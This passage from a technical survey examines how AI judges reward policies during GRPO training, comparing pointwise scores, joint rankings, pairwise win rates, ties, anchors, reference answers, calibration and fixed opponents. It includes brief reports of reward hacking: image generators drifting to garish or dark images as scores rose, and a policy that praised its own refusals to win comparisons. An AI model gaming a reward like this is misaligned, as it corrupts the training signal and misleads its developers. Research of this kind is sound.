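With scores, the policy learns mainly to avoid A, but with win rates it also learns to prefer D to B. That is useful if D really is better and harmful if the 0.2-point difference is noise. Any group of four responses without ties or contradictions gives these same four advantages, however much or little they differ in quality.

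The alternative is a joint ranking, in which the judge reads the whole group at once, ranks the responses and gives each a score consistent with the ranking. This takes one call, and the scores can show that the top response was much better than the second.

### Joint ranking in translation

Yang and colleagues tested joint ranking in their work on machine translation, *GRRM*. They gave two judges the same translations, either one at a time or as a group, and recorded the saturation rate on seven datasets. These are the lowest and highest rates for each judge:

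| Judge | One at a time | As a group |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.2–64.0% | 22.0–39.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18.6–47.4% | 3.4–13.1% |

Gemini's remaining saturation is less serious than it looks. Most datasets had groups of two to four translations, usually four, so even a judge that gave the top score to exactly one translation per group would have a saturation rate of about 29%.

Lower saturation helps only if the new differences are correct, so Yang and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs for which the judge's verdict of better, worse or equal matched a reference. For five ordinary test sets, the reference came from human ratings. A sixth set contained difficult passages with idioms, slang and specialist terms. Each pair in that set consisted of an expert's translation and a weak model's, and the expert's was assumed to be better.

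| Judge | Method | Five ordinary sets | Difficult passages | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | One at a time | 57.2% | 51.3% | 56.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | As a group | 66.4% | 88.9% | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | One at a time | 52.6% | 47.2% | 51.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | As a group | 64.9% | 81.8% | 67.7% |
| Small trained judge | One at a time | 50.6% | 38.4% | 48.6% |
| GRRM | As a group | 62.5% | 73.9% | 64.4% |
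| Bradley-Terry reward model | One at a time | 62.8% | 58.8% | 62.1% |

Gemini's average rose from 56.17% to 70.11%; random verdicts would score 40.04%. Part of the gain arises because this measure counts every tie on the difficult passages as an error. But ties can't explain all of it. Even if all of Gemini's pointwise errors on those passages had been ties and a coin toss had settled each one, its accuracy there would have been only 75.6%, well short of the 88.9% it actually scored.

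The ordinary test groups were probably easier to rank than a policy's own responses. Human ratings of randomly chosen translations clustered near the ceiling, so Yang and colleagues included the best-rated and worst-rated translations of the sentence in each group.

Large judges are too slow and expensive to run inside the training loop, so the researchers also trained a small one, the Group Relative Reward Model (GRRM), based on Qwen2.5-7B. It first learned to imitate Gemini's analyses of groups of Chinese and English translations. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for ordering pairs correctly and for getting the gaps between scores right. It received no reward if its written ranking contradicted its scores.

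On ordinary text, GRRM did no better than the Bradley-Terry reward model, which was trained on pairs of translations but scores each one alone. Much of the benefit on ordinary text therefore seems to come from training on comparisons, while seeing the whole group matters for the difficult passages.

Yang and colleagues then trained translation policies with GRPO, using four responses per prompt. Rewards from the small pointwise judge climbed close to the ceiling early in training and levelled off. GRRM's rewards rose more slowly and stayed below the ceiling. That curve is weak evidence of progress, since GRRM scores a translation relative to the rest of its group. The trained policies are better evidence. Here gpt-oss-120b grades their translations out of 100:

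| Source of the reward | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 85.50 | 76.80 | 65.71 |
| Small pointwise judge | 89.01 | 45.54 | 8.15 |
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 88.86 | 76.99 | 64.93 |
| BLEURT, an automatic metric | 88.21 | 85.52 | 82.00 |
| GRRM | 89.85 | 87.91 | 83.86 |

The pointwise judge worked for translation into English but failed badly for translation from English, where the policy tended to answer in English whatever the target language. Yang and colleagues saw the same behaviour with the Bradley-Terry model, which has no maximum score, so a ceiling can't be the only cause. GRRM could penalise an English answer when another response in the group used the right language. If all four had been in English, a relative ranking would have had no response in the right language to place above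 them.

BLEURT, which needs no judge because it compares each translation with a human one, did nearly as well as GRRM on the seven other languages. GRRM's advantage was larger on the difficult passages. On those, a GRRM-trained policy roughly matched DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, with R1 itself as the grader. The policy scored 88.58 to R1's 87.95 into English, and 83.33 to R1's 84.40 into Chinese. These grades all come from AI judges. BLEURT scores for ordinary Chinese-to-English translation barely rose, from 67.07 to 67.41.

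### Pairwise comparison of images

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev. Reward models give very similar scores to images made from the same prompt, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation of those scores. Wang and colleagues blame reward hacking on the "illusory advantage" that this division creates. With the reward model HPSv2, scores kept rising while the images collapsed into garish colours at around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images became unnaturally dark.

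Their method compares all pairs among the eight images for a prompt and uses win rates as rewards. Two benchmarks measured how faithfully the trained generators followed their prompts:

| Source of the reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rates calculated from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
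| Win rates from a pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Compared with UnifiedReward's scores, the pairwise judge helped most with logical relationships, where results rose from 32.05 to 44.09, and with text inside images, where they rose from 34.44 to 47.13.

Calculating win rates from the old scores isolates the effect of the formula, because the reward model stays the same. This change greatly reduced the drift towards dark images, but it accounts for only 0.70 of the 5.84 points gained on UniGenBench. The rest came with the switch to a pairwise judge, UnifiedReward-Think. Because this judge is also a different model, the experiment doesn't show how much pairwise comparison itself contributed.

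Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to win rates having a wider spread than scores. A wider spread alone can't explain it, because GRPO divides by the spread. But win rates also limit how far one image can stand out. In a strict ranking of eight images, the largest advantage is 1.53, whereas a single high score among eight can produce an advantage of 2.65. An image that exploits a quirk of the reward model may therefore have less influence on training.

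The method also tolerated some wrong verdicts. When Wang and colleagues reversed 10% of the verdicts at random, the UniGenBench score fell only to 67.92. Each image's win rate averages seven verdicts, which reduces the effect of any one error.

### Scoring, ranking and comparing the same material

A fairer test of the question format keeps the judge and the material fixed and gives half credit for ties. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) ran such a test on LunarLander, a simulated game in which a spacecraft must land gently on a pad. Two Gemini models read 2,046 descriptions of landing attempts. They scored each description from 0 to 10, ranked whole groups, or chose the better of two. The game's reward supplied the correct order.

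| Judge | Accuracy from scores | From group rankings | From direct comparisons | Pairs with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 50% |

Rankings and comparisons beat scores by 7 to 10 points for both judges, and the intervals around these gaps exclude zero. Flash, the stronger judge, was better than Flash-Lite at ranking but worse at scoring. It gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, which left half of the pairs tied. Even when its scores differed, they favoured the better attempt only about 61% of the time.

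Group ranking did almost as well as direct comparison and needed far fewer calls. Neither was very accurate, partly because the game gives no landing bonus to some landers that are standing still on the pad with their engines firing slightly, a rule the judges' instructions didn't mention. Both judges ranked the landers correctly almost every time when only one had crashed, but every format was close to chance when the two attempts were nearly equal.

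### Eight equal responses

Suppose a policy has mastered a prompt and all eight of its responses are equally good. If a pointwise judge gives each a 10, the policy doesn't change. A judge that has to rank them from first to eighth produces these advantages:

| Place | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | +1.53 | +1.09 | +0.65 | +0.22 | −0.22 | −0.65 | −1.09 | −1.53 |

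All of this is noise, and it is as large as the signal from a group with real differences. The policy had mastered 80 of the 100 prompts in the earlier batch. A pointwise judge with occasional stray 9s produced noise-only updates for about 46 of those 80, while forced ranking produces them for all 80.

Random rankings average out over many groups, but judges don't always break ties at random. If a judge picked the longer of two equal responses about 69% of the time, as in the *PRIMEAPE* benchmark, and did so independently for all 28 pairs in a group of eight equal responses, the longest would have an average advantage of about +0.9 and the shortest about −0.9. The policy would learn to write longer responses to prompts it had already mastered.

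Yu's experiment shows that training can fail when most comparisons are close. Flash-Lite's rankings were the only training signal, and its instructions also required the lander to finish on the left half of the pad. Before training, Flash-Lite had picked the correct side in 98% of test pairs, but in the first five runs every lander crashed in every episode. Early in training, Flash-Lite was almost always comparing one crash with another, and the descriptions left out the lander's speed and leg contact.

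Adding those details raised accuracy on clearly different crashes from 74% to 78%, but accuracy on nearly equal ones stayed at 53%. In five new runs, 99% of the episodes that didn't end in a crash finished on the left. Only 27% of episodes ended in a landing, compared with 92% when the simulator supplied correct comparisons.

Errors on close pairs do little harm when other pairs supply a clear signal. In a separate simulation, Yu corrupted about a quarter of the correct verdicts. The final score dropped only from 262 to 258 when the errors fell on close pairs, but it dropped to 70 when they fell on pairs regardless of difficulty. But a policy that has mastered most of its prompts produces few clear pairs, as does one that always crashes.

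### Allowing ties

A judge allowed to declare ties doesn't have to invent an order. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, eight tied responses all have a win rate of 0.5 and an advantage of zero. GRRM can write a ranking such as A > B = C, and its training rewarded it for reproducing the ties in the reference ranking. Yu's ranking prompt included an instruction to put equally good descriptions in the same tier.

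Allowing ties isn't enough, because judges seldom declare them. In Yu's test, Flash declared ties on only 2.7% of pairs, even though its verdicts on the closest pairs were little better than guesses. A developer can create more ties by asking about each pair twice, with the order swapped, and recording a tie when the verdicts disagree. This catches verdicts that depend only on position. But if the judge guesses independently each time, the two verdicts will agree half the time, so half of the false winners will still be recorded.

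GRPO's division by the standard deviation also makes ties less effective. Suppose the judge correctly ties 27 of the 28 pairs and names a winner in the other. The winner's win rate is 0.571, the loser's is 0.429, and the rest are at 0.5. The standard deviation is 0.036, so the winner gets an advantage of +2 and the loser −2, both larger in magnitude than first and last place get in a strict ranking. Such errors would be common, because a judge that ties each equal pair 90% of the time would tie all 28 in only about 5% of groups.

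Without the division, the single false verdict gives advantages of only ±0.07, compared with ±0.5 for first and last place in a strict ranking. A developer therefore needs to both allow ties and remove the division. Removing the division alone does not help with strict rankings, because their win rates have the same spread in every group. GRRM's translation training allowed ties and largely copied a setup that left out the division, but no run tested the two changes separately.

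### Position and style

Judges may favour whichever response they read first. Yu proves that this adds noise but doesn't push the policy in any particular direction, provided the order is unrelated to the responses. In the LunarLander simulation, position bias lowered the final score only from 262 to 250. Responses sampled from one policy are in random order. But if the software lists them in the order they finished, short responses come first, and position bias becomes length bias unless the responses are shuffled.

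Shuffling the order of the responses can't remove a preference for long, confident or heavily formatted ones, because a response keeps its style in either position. Comparison can make such a preference matter more. A pointwise judge that slightly prefers long answers might still give two good ones a 10 each, while a comparative judge with the same preference picks the longer one.

Comparison also does not protect against responses designed to impress the judge. Liu and colleagues' policy, which praised its own refusals, won most of its pairwise comparisons too.

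### Absolute quality and the number of calls

Yang and colleagues warn that a relative judge may give a high score to the best translation in a group even if every translation is bad. GRPO with ordinary scores also rewards the best of a bad group, but it doesn't change the policy if the judge gives every response a 2. A forced ranking would still reward whichever of those bad responses the judge ranked first.

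The developer also can't use win rates to track progress, because they average 0.5 in every group however good the policy becomes. Instead, the developer can score a few responses pointwise in a separate check, or compare each response with a fixed reference, as described in "Anchoring scores to fixed reference points". Wang and colleagues combined their win rates with an absolute score for how well an image matched its prompt. The UniGenBench score rose from 69.46 to 70.02, but all four measures of image quality fell slightly.

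Comparing every pair takes $G(G-1)/2$ calls per group, or 28 for eight responses and 120 for sixteen. In *Pref-GRPO*, the calls ran in parallel, so the time grew more slowly than their number. These are the figures for one training step:

| Images per prompt | Calls, separate scores | Time | Calls, all pairs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 3 s | 112 | 7 s |
| 16 | 64 | 5 s | 480 | 22 s |

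A language-model judge that reasons at length before each verdict would take longer. A joint ranking needs only one call per group, but GRRM was trained on groups of at most four and may be less accurate on much larger ones.

Yu tested ways to use fewer comparisons in games that last many steps. Comparing all pairs at every tenth step used about 10% of the comparisons and kept 99% of the performance on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. Comparing one random pair at every step used about 15% and kept 81%. A single comparison gives each side only a win or a loss, which is a very noisy reward. These results suggest that a developer with a limited budget should compare all pairs for fewer prompts rather than a few pairs for every prompt, although Yu didn't test this on written responses.

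### What a policy learns from win rates

With ordinary rewards, subtracting the group's mean reduces noise without changing what the policy learns on average, because one response has no effect on another's reward. Win rates break this condition, since a better response lowers the rewards of the others. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, work out the consequences for GRPO without the division. On average, the update favours a response $y$ in proportion to

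$$\text{own}(y) - \frac{1}{G-1}\,\text{ext}(y)$$

Here $\text{own}(y)$ is the expected reward of response $y$, and $\text{ext}(y)$ is the expected total reward of the other responses in the group when $y$ is included. The minus sign means GRPO credits a response for lowering the others' rewards.

Win rates in a group always add up to $G/2$, so $\text{ext}(y)$ equals $G/2 - \text{own}(y)$. Leaving out a constant, the expression becomes

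$$\frac{G}{G-1}\,\text{own}(y)$$

If the win rate is the only reward, this factor makes the update slightly larger. The factor matters when the developer adds another reward, such as a formatting check, because the win rate then counts for more than intended. The win rate's weight doubles with two responses per group and rises by 14% with eight.

Training on win rates can improve a policy even though no policy can raise its group's average win rate. Yu shows that the average update, again without the division, increases the policy's chance of beating a frozen copy of itself. If each response has a fixed quality and the judge is accurate, the update favours better responses.

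GRPO can badly distort other rewards that depend on the group. If a judge sees two responses together and gives both the same bonus for differing from each other, subtracting the mean reward removes the bonus. With eight responses, GRPO keeps only three-sevenths of the bonus's proper weight. Gao and colleagues tested a similar reward by training a model to reproduce the spread of answers in opinion surveys. With two responses per question, GRPO raised the squared error from 0.197 to 0.491 as the model settled on the majority answer. Their corrected method, which credits each response for its effect on the whole group, lowered the error to 0.081.

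Pairwise verdicts can also form a cycle, with a judge preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. If A, B and C are styles the policy can write in, none is the best, and training favours whichever one beats the style that is currently most common. Gao and colleagues show that an update built from such comparisons need not be the gradient of any objective, so the policy can keep changing without getting better by any fixed measure.

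Developers can check how consistent a judge is by counting these cycles. A judge that follows a consistent order produces none, while one that picks winners at random produces a cycle in a quarter of all triples on average, or 14 of the 56 triples in a group of eight. This check doesn't work on a joint ranking, which can't contain a cycle.

Even consistent comparisons favour the option that wins more often over the one with the better average. In an example from Yu, one option always earns 0 points. The other earns 1 point 90% of the time and loses 20 points the rest of the time, for an average of −1.1. The risky option wins nine comparisons out of ten, and all 20 simulated runs trained on comparisons chose it. So did all 20 runs of GRPO with ordinary scores and the division. Without the division, GRPO with scores chose the safe option every time, because a loss of 20 then counted for far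 more than a gain of 1. A win rate counts a large loss and a small gain as one comparison each, so a style of medical advice that usually reads slightly better but is occasionally dangerous could win in the same way.

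## Anchoring scores to fixed reference points

A ranking shows which response in a group is best, but not whether any of them is good. An anchor gives a score a meaning that doesn't depend on the rest of the group. It can be a description of what an 8 looks like, an example answer or a fixed opponent. Employers and survey researchers have long used anchors to make ratings from different people comparable. In training, an anchor is useful only if it also helps the judge distinguish between responses to the same prompt.

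### Anchors for human raters

In 1963 the psychologists Smith and Kendall introduced behaviourally anchored rating scales, which attach examples of behaviour to points on the scale. On a scale for teaching, the example at 2 might be "reads the slides aloud" and the example at 6 might be "answers a question with a fresh illustration".

Studies disagree on whether anchored scales reduce leniency. In *An empirical comparison of the relative effects of rater response biases* (1974), 30 graduate students rated three professors on scales with and without anchors, and the ratings were too generous on every scale. Some later workplace studies found less leniency with anchored scales, while others found no advantage.

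Leniency may be the wrong test of a rating scale, though. In *Evidence for the Effectiveness of an Alternative Multisource Performance Rating Methodology*, Hoffman, Gorman and colleagues (2012) point out that leniency is only weakly related to inaccuracy. They therefore doubt the many studies that dismissed redesigned scales because ratings stayed high.

Anchors can also introduce errors. In *Behavioral Anchors as a Source of Bias in Rating*, 180 people watched and rated videotaped lectures. The rating scales were anchored with examples that came from the tapes but didn't represent the lecturer's overall performance. Ratings shifted towards the examples, whether people read the scale before or after watching.

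Frame-of-reference training gives raters a shared standard before they start. A trainer describes behaviour at different levels, the raters score a practice video, and the trainer explains what the scores should have been. Gorman, Jackson and colleagues, in *Beyond rating accuracy*, combined four studies in which 302 students received this training and 169 received a general session of the same length. All of them then rated a weak and a strong manager on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the average overall ratings:

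| | Trained raters | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Weak manager | 2.67 | 2.94 |
| Strong manager | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| Gap | 1.19 | 0.99 |

Training lowered the weak manager's rating by about 0.4 standard deviations and the strong manager's by about 0.1. The difference between the two performances explained 54.6% of the variance in the trained raters' scores, compared with 33.5% in the control group. The benefit came almost entirely from recognising weak performance. The studies included only one strong manager, so they couldn't test whether training helps raters distinguish between two strong performers, which a judge near its ceiling has to do.

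In the meta-analysis *Rater training revisited*, Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012) confirmed that the training improves accuracy. One of the measures that improved most was the correlation between a rater's scores and expert scores, which a rater's overall leniency doesn't affect.

A judge prompt can include the same material as rater training, but not the discussion with a trainer. Hoffman and colleagues printed definitions and examples of good and bad behaviour on the rating form. In their laboratory study, raters using this form were more accurate than a control group and about as accurate as raters who attended the training. Descriptions without examples may be weaker. *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, which tested handlers of search dogs, concluded that a written list of benchmarks was not enough for some raters.

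Anchoring vignettes, which Gary King and colleagues introduced in 2004, correct the scores afterwards. People rate both themselves and short descriptions of fictional people on the same scale. In one survey, Chinese respondents reported more say in government than Mexican respondents. When King and colleagues compared each self-rating with the same person's ratings of the vignettes, the order reversed.

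With two vignettes, the corrected score runs from 1 (below both) to 5 (above both), and a response that falls between them gets a 3. If an AI judge gives the vignettes 6 and 9, responses scoring 7 and 8 both become a 3, and all responses scoring 10 become a 5. Because the correction can create ties but can't break them, it can't restore a training signal within a group, though it could help a developer compare two judges. No experiment appears to have used vignettes to correct a training reward.

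### Stricter scores and wider differences

Lowering every score in a group equally leaves the advantages unchanged, but a stricter standard can help if it applies before the scores are capped. Suppose a judge internally estimates each response's quality, rounds the estimate to a whole number, and records anything above 10 as 10. The table shows two groups of four responses and what happens if an anchor either lowers every estimate by two points or quadruples each estimate's distance from 9.

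| Internal estimates | Recorded scores | Stricter by 2 points | Differences four times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6, 10.3, 11.2, 12.0 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 8, 8, 9, 10 | 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| 8.6, 8.8, 9.1, 9.3 | 9, 9, 9, 9 | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7, 8, 9, 10 |

In the first group, the top score is too easy to reach, so a stricter standard leaves room for higher scores. In the second group, the judge has compressed the differences between responses, and only widening them breaks the ties. However, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any uniform stretch, so wider differences help only when they break ties or grow more than the judge's noise.

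The tie rate and the accuracy of the ranking within each prompt are therefore the useful measures of whether an anchor works, but a fall in the average score is not evidence that it does.

### Descriptions and examples in the prompt

The simplest anchor for an AI judge is a written description of each score. Shan and Shao describe such scales as a compromise between separating responses and keeping scores calibrated, but measure neither effect. The two Qwen judges in Son and colleagues' experiment had such descriptions and still gave most solutions scores near 10. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared policies trained with and without these descriptions.

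Scored examples have been tested more. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, had Gemini 3 Flash grade university students' chemistry answers against yes-or-no criteria. Adding five graded answers to the prompt raised the model's agreement with human graders from 78.0% to 80.7% of 819 verdicts. The added examples corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong.

The benefit depended on the judge. On a set of chatbot conversations, Rao and Callison-Burch removed three examples from the prompt and counted how often each judge still gave exactly the right label:

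| Judge | With examples | Change without them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.4% | −0.6 points |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 51.0% | −2.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.4% | +2.1 points |

They ran each version once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The measure also counts correct labels rather than correct rankings. In a related test without examples, Gemini's overall scores were 0.17 too high on average but had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the reference scores. Examples that removed the excess without changing the order would make the labels more accurate but leave every advantage the same.

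Rao and Callison-Burch also trained a policy on rubric scores, but they didn't compare training with and without examples.

### A reference answer beside the response

A reference answer shows the judge what a good response to a specific prompt looks like. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested references on five datasets in which people had chosen the better of two responses. GPT-4o wrote most of the references. The judges either compared the two responses directly or scored each separately from 1 to 5.

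| Judges | Method | Accuracy without reference | Accuracy with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 open models | Direct comparison | 72.3% | 79.1% |
| 11 open models | Separate scores | 67.8% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o | Direct comparison | 86.9% | 87.6% |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Separate scores | 80.0% | 81.7% |

These figures concern responses to the same instruction, so a uniform drop in scores couldn't have produced the gains. But when the judge scores each response separately, accuracy can rise because the reference breaks ties or because it corrects wrong rankings, and the figures don't distinguish the two.

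The instructions mattered as much as the reference. Adding a reference to an older prompt, with little guidance on how to use it, gave an accuracy of only 74.0% in direct comparisons. A better prompt reached 73.7% without a reference and 79.1% with one, so the reference itself added about 5.4 points. It helped weak judges most, raising Mistral 7B from 61.2% to 69.6% but Llama 3.1 70B only from 85.6% to 85.9%.

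A judge can also write its own reference. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a judge's false-positive rate fell from 71.9% to 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before seeing the candidate's. This would greatly improve training as long as the judge still accepted most correct answers. But in Shi and colleagues' test, self-written references raised accuracy only from 72.3% to 73.3%. One likely reason for the difference is that a judge can check whether two factual answers match, while two good replies to an open question may have little in common.

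Shi and colleagues also measured the effect on training. They trained two small models to imitate 60,000 references written by DeepSeek-V3. Each model then wrote five responses per prompt and judged them itself by comparing every pair. The best and worst responses became a preference pair for DPO. The table shows scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which an AI judge compares responses with those of a GPT-4 model.

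| Source of preferences | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5 7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5 7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Word overlap with reference | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Judge without reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Judge with reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

The reference added between 2.3 and 5.6 points. The smallest gain is within the margin of error, but all four results improved. This is the best evidence that an anchor can improve a trained policy. It doesn't show that a reference can fix saturated scores, because the judge made direct comparisons and had no top score.

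### Copying the surface of the reference

A judge given a reference may reward responses for resembling the reference. The policy could then learn to copy its length, layout and common phrases, which are easier to copy than its accuracy.

Shi and colleagues tested a prompt that asked which response was more similar to the reference in meaning and style. It worked fairly well for the 11 open models, with an accuracy of 77.7%. But GPT-4o's accuracy was lower with this prompt (84.6%) than with no reference (86.9%). A strong judge evidently loses useful information when it assesses similarity to a reference instead of quality.

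In training, too, rewarding word overlap was much less effective than rewarding the judge's score, whether or not the judge was given a reference. BLEURT, which also compares a response with a human-written one, did far better in the translation experiment described earlier, probably because good translations of a sentence resemble each other more than good answers to an open question do.

Even the better prompt told the judge to discourage content that went beyond the reference. That could penalise a policy for an insight the reference lacks, making the reference itself a ceiling. For the Qwen model, references helped much more with coding and mathematics than with creative tasks.

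These results don't show how much the policies copied, because both models had already learned to imitate the references before DPO began. A developer could test the judge directly by rewriting a good response in the reference's style and checking whether its score rises. Using references from several models should reduce the influence of any one model's style. When judges took a majority vote over several references, their accuracy on four datasets rose from 78.2% to 78.9%.

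### Calibrating the judge

Calibration adjusts a judge's scores to match an outside standard. If people give an average score of 7.5 to the responses that a judge scores 10, calibration can replace every 10 with 7.5. This corrects the average but doesn't separate the responses that the judge had tied at 10.

Calibrating a probability can change the size of the differences. A common method, the Platt fit, uses labelled examples to choose two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and converts the judge's probability $p$ into

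$$r = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a \log\frac{p}{1-p} + b)}}$$

Suppose an overconfident judge gives two responses probabilities of 0.98 and 0.995 of being correct. With $a = 1$ and $b = -3$, these become 0.71 and 0.91, so the gap grows from 0.015 to 0.20. The fit keeps the responses in the same order and enlarges differences caused by noise just as much. In a group with only two distinct scores, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel the change completely.

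Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems with a variant of GRPO that leaves out the division. They calibrated the judge on 1,024 solutions from other models, labelled as correct or incorrect. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, changed as follows:

| Source of the reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
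| Random rewards | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge, calibrated | 75.5% |
| Judge trained to make decisions, calibrated | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

A calibrated judge can therefore train a policy about as well as an answer key on these problems. The experiment doesn't show how much calibration contributed, since Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated both judges. In 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, and neither judge gave much useful signal. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained policies with the same judge before and after calibration to human ratings.

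Calibration can also become inaccurate when the responses change. On harder problems, the judge's average probability was 0.28, although only 17% of the answers were correct. Correct answers received an average of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller gap than under the answer key, which gives 1 and 0. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about 100 labelled answers to such problems. A policy that improves during training also changes the mix of responses, so a developer would need to repeat the check.

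### A fixed opponent

A judge can also compare each response with a fixed opponent, such as an older model's answer to the same prompt. The reward is either 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, or the judge's probability of a win. A group of eight responses then needs eight comparisons, instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. Unlike win rates within a group, the average reward can rise as the policy improves.

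It can't rise forever, because the policy eventually wins almost every time. In the Bradley-Terry model, a small gain in quality raises the win rate $P$ in proportion to $P(1-P)$, which shrinks towards zero as $P$ approaches 1. The last column shows how often eight responses of equal quality would all win, if the verdicts were independent:

| Lead over the opponent | Win rate | Gain from one more unit | Groups of eight with only wins |
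|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | +0.23 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 0.73 | +0.15 | 8% |
| 2 | 0.88 | +0.07 | 36% |
| 3 | 0.95 | +0.03 | 68% |
| 4 | 0.98 | +0.01 | 86% |

The first unit of improvement raises the win rate from 0.50 to 0.73, but the fourth raises it only from 0.95 to 0.98. By then, more than two-thirds of groups consist entirely of wins and cause no update. Using the judge's probability as the reward avoids exact ties, but the differences between responses are small and noise can easily outweigh them.

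An opponent that is too strong creates a floor instead. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, ranked 22 models on 750 prompts, using each model in turn as the opponent for the others. OpenAI's o3, the strongest, beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, so those comparisons couldn't show which of the others was better. With o3 as the opponent, two models received different verdicts on the same prompt only 45% of the time, compared with 61% with o3-mini, the best choice.

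The choice also affected the final rankings. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, rankings based on o3 correlated at 0.82 with the ranking from all possible comparisons, while those based on the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B correlated at 0.96. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a trial on ten prompts was usually enough to identify the least informative opponents.

They compared different models, whereas GRPO compares several responses from one policy, which are likely to be closer in quality. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained policies against opponents of different strengths. An evenly matched opponent also adds noise to the reward. If all eight responses in a group are equally good and each has a 50% chance of winning, over 99% of groups will contain both wins and losses, and GRPO will favor the winning responses even though they won by chance.

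### Replacing the opponent

Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the opponent has to change as the models under comparison improve. In training, a developer could replace the opponent with a recent copy of the policy whenever the win rate reaches, say, 0.88. The win rate would then fall back to about 0.50, where further improvement changes it the most.

Win rates from different stages are no longer comparable once the opponent changes. A policy that beats its first opponent 80% of the time and a stronger, later one 60% of the time may have improved a great deal. To put both results on one scale, the developer can have the two opponents compete. If the new opponent beats the old one 88% of the time, it is 2 units better on a log-odds scale. A policy that beats the new opponent 73% of the time is 1 unit better still, so it should beat the old opponent about 95% of the time.

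Over a long run, a chain of such comparisons measures progress more precisely than a direct match. A policy 6 units above its first opponent would lose only about one comparison in 500, so a direct estimate would depend on one or two verdicts. Three links of 2 units each, with 500 comparisons per link, would estimate the total difference to within about half a unit 95% of the time.

The chain works only if the judge's preferences don't form cycles. If they do, a policy could beat each new opponent without getting further ahead of the first. Occasional matches against the first opponent would reveal this. For example, the chain's estimate is wrong if it puts the policy 6 units ahead of the first opponent but the policy loses 50 of 500 comparisons against it.

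## Harder criteria and harder prompts

When every response gets full marks on a rubric, a developer can write criteria that fewer responses meet or choose prompts that the policy answers less well. Item response theory, which describes how a test's precision varies with ability, shows how hard the criteria should be.

### Difficulty, discrimination and information

The theory's two-parameter model gives each criterion a difficulty $b$ and a discrimination $a$. A response of quality $z$ meets the criterion with probability

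$$P(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(z-b)}}$$

A criterion's difficulty is the quality level at which a response has a 50% chance of meeting it. Its discrimination is how sharply that chance rises around that level. A response one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance of meeting the criterion if the discrimination is 1, and a 95% chance if it is 3. If the discrimination is 0, every response has a 50% chance.

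Item information measures how much one verdict reveals about quality. It is the squared slope of the curve divided by the variance of the verdict. The slope is $aP(1-P)$ and the variance is $P(1-P)$, so

$$I = \frac{a^2P^2(1-P)^2}{P(1-P)} = a^2P(1-P)$$

In the Rasch model, every criterion has a discrimination of 1 and provides information $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the pass rate. If the verdicts on a response are independent given its quality, their information adds up, and the typical error in the estimated quality is 1 divided by the square root of the total.

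| Pass rate | Information | Pass rate of a response one unit better | Criteria needed for an error of 0.5 | Groups of eight with identical verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 73% | 16 | 0.8% |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 98.1% | about 84 | 66% |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 99.6% | about 404 | 92% |

Criteria can also be too hard. A criterion that 5% of responses meet carries as little information as one that 95% meet. A 50% pass rate doesn't guarantee information either, because a judge that decides by coin toss would pass about half the responses without distinguishing better ones from worse ones.

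### Adaptive and above-level tests

Adaptive testing software uses this calculation to choose questions. It estimates a pupil's ability from the answers so far and picks the question that gives the most information at that level. A pupil who keeps answering correctly gets harder questions, and the test takes fewer questions to reach a given precision than a fixed test does.

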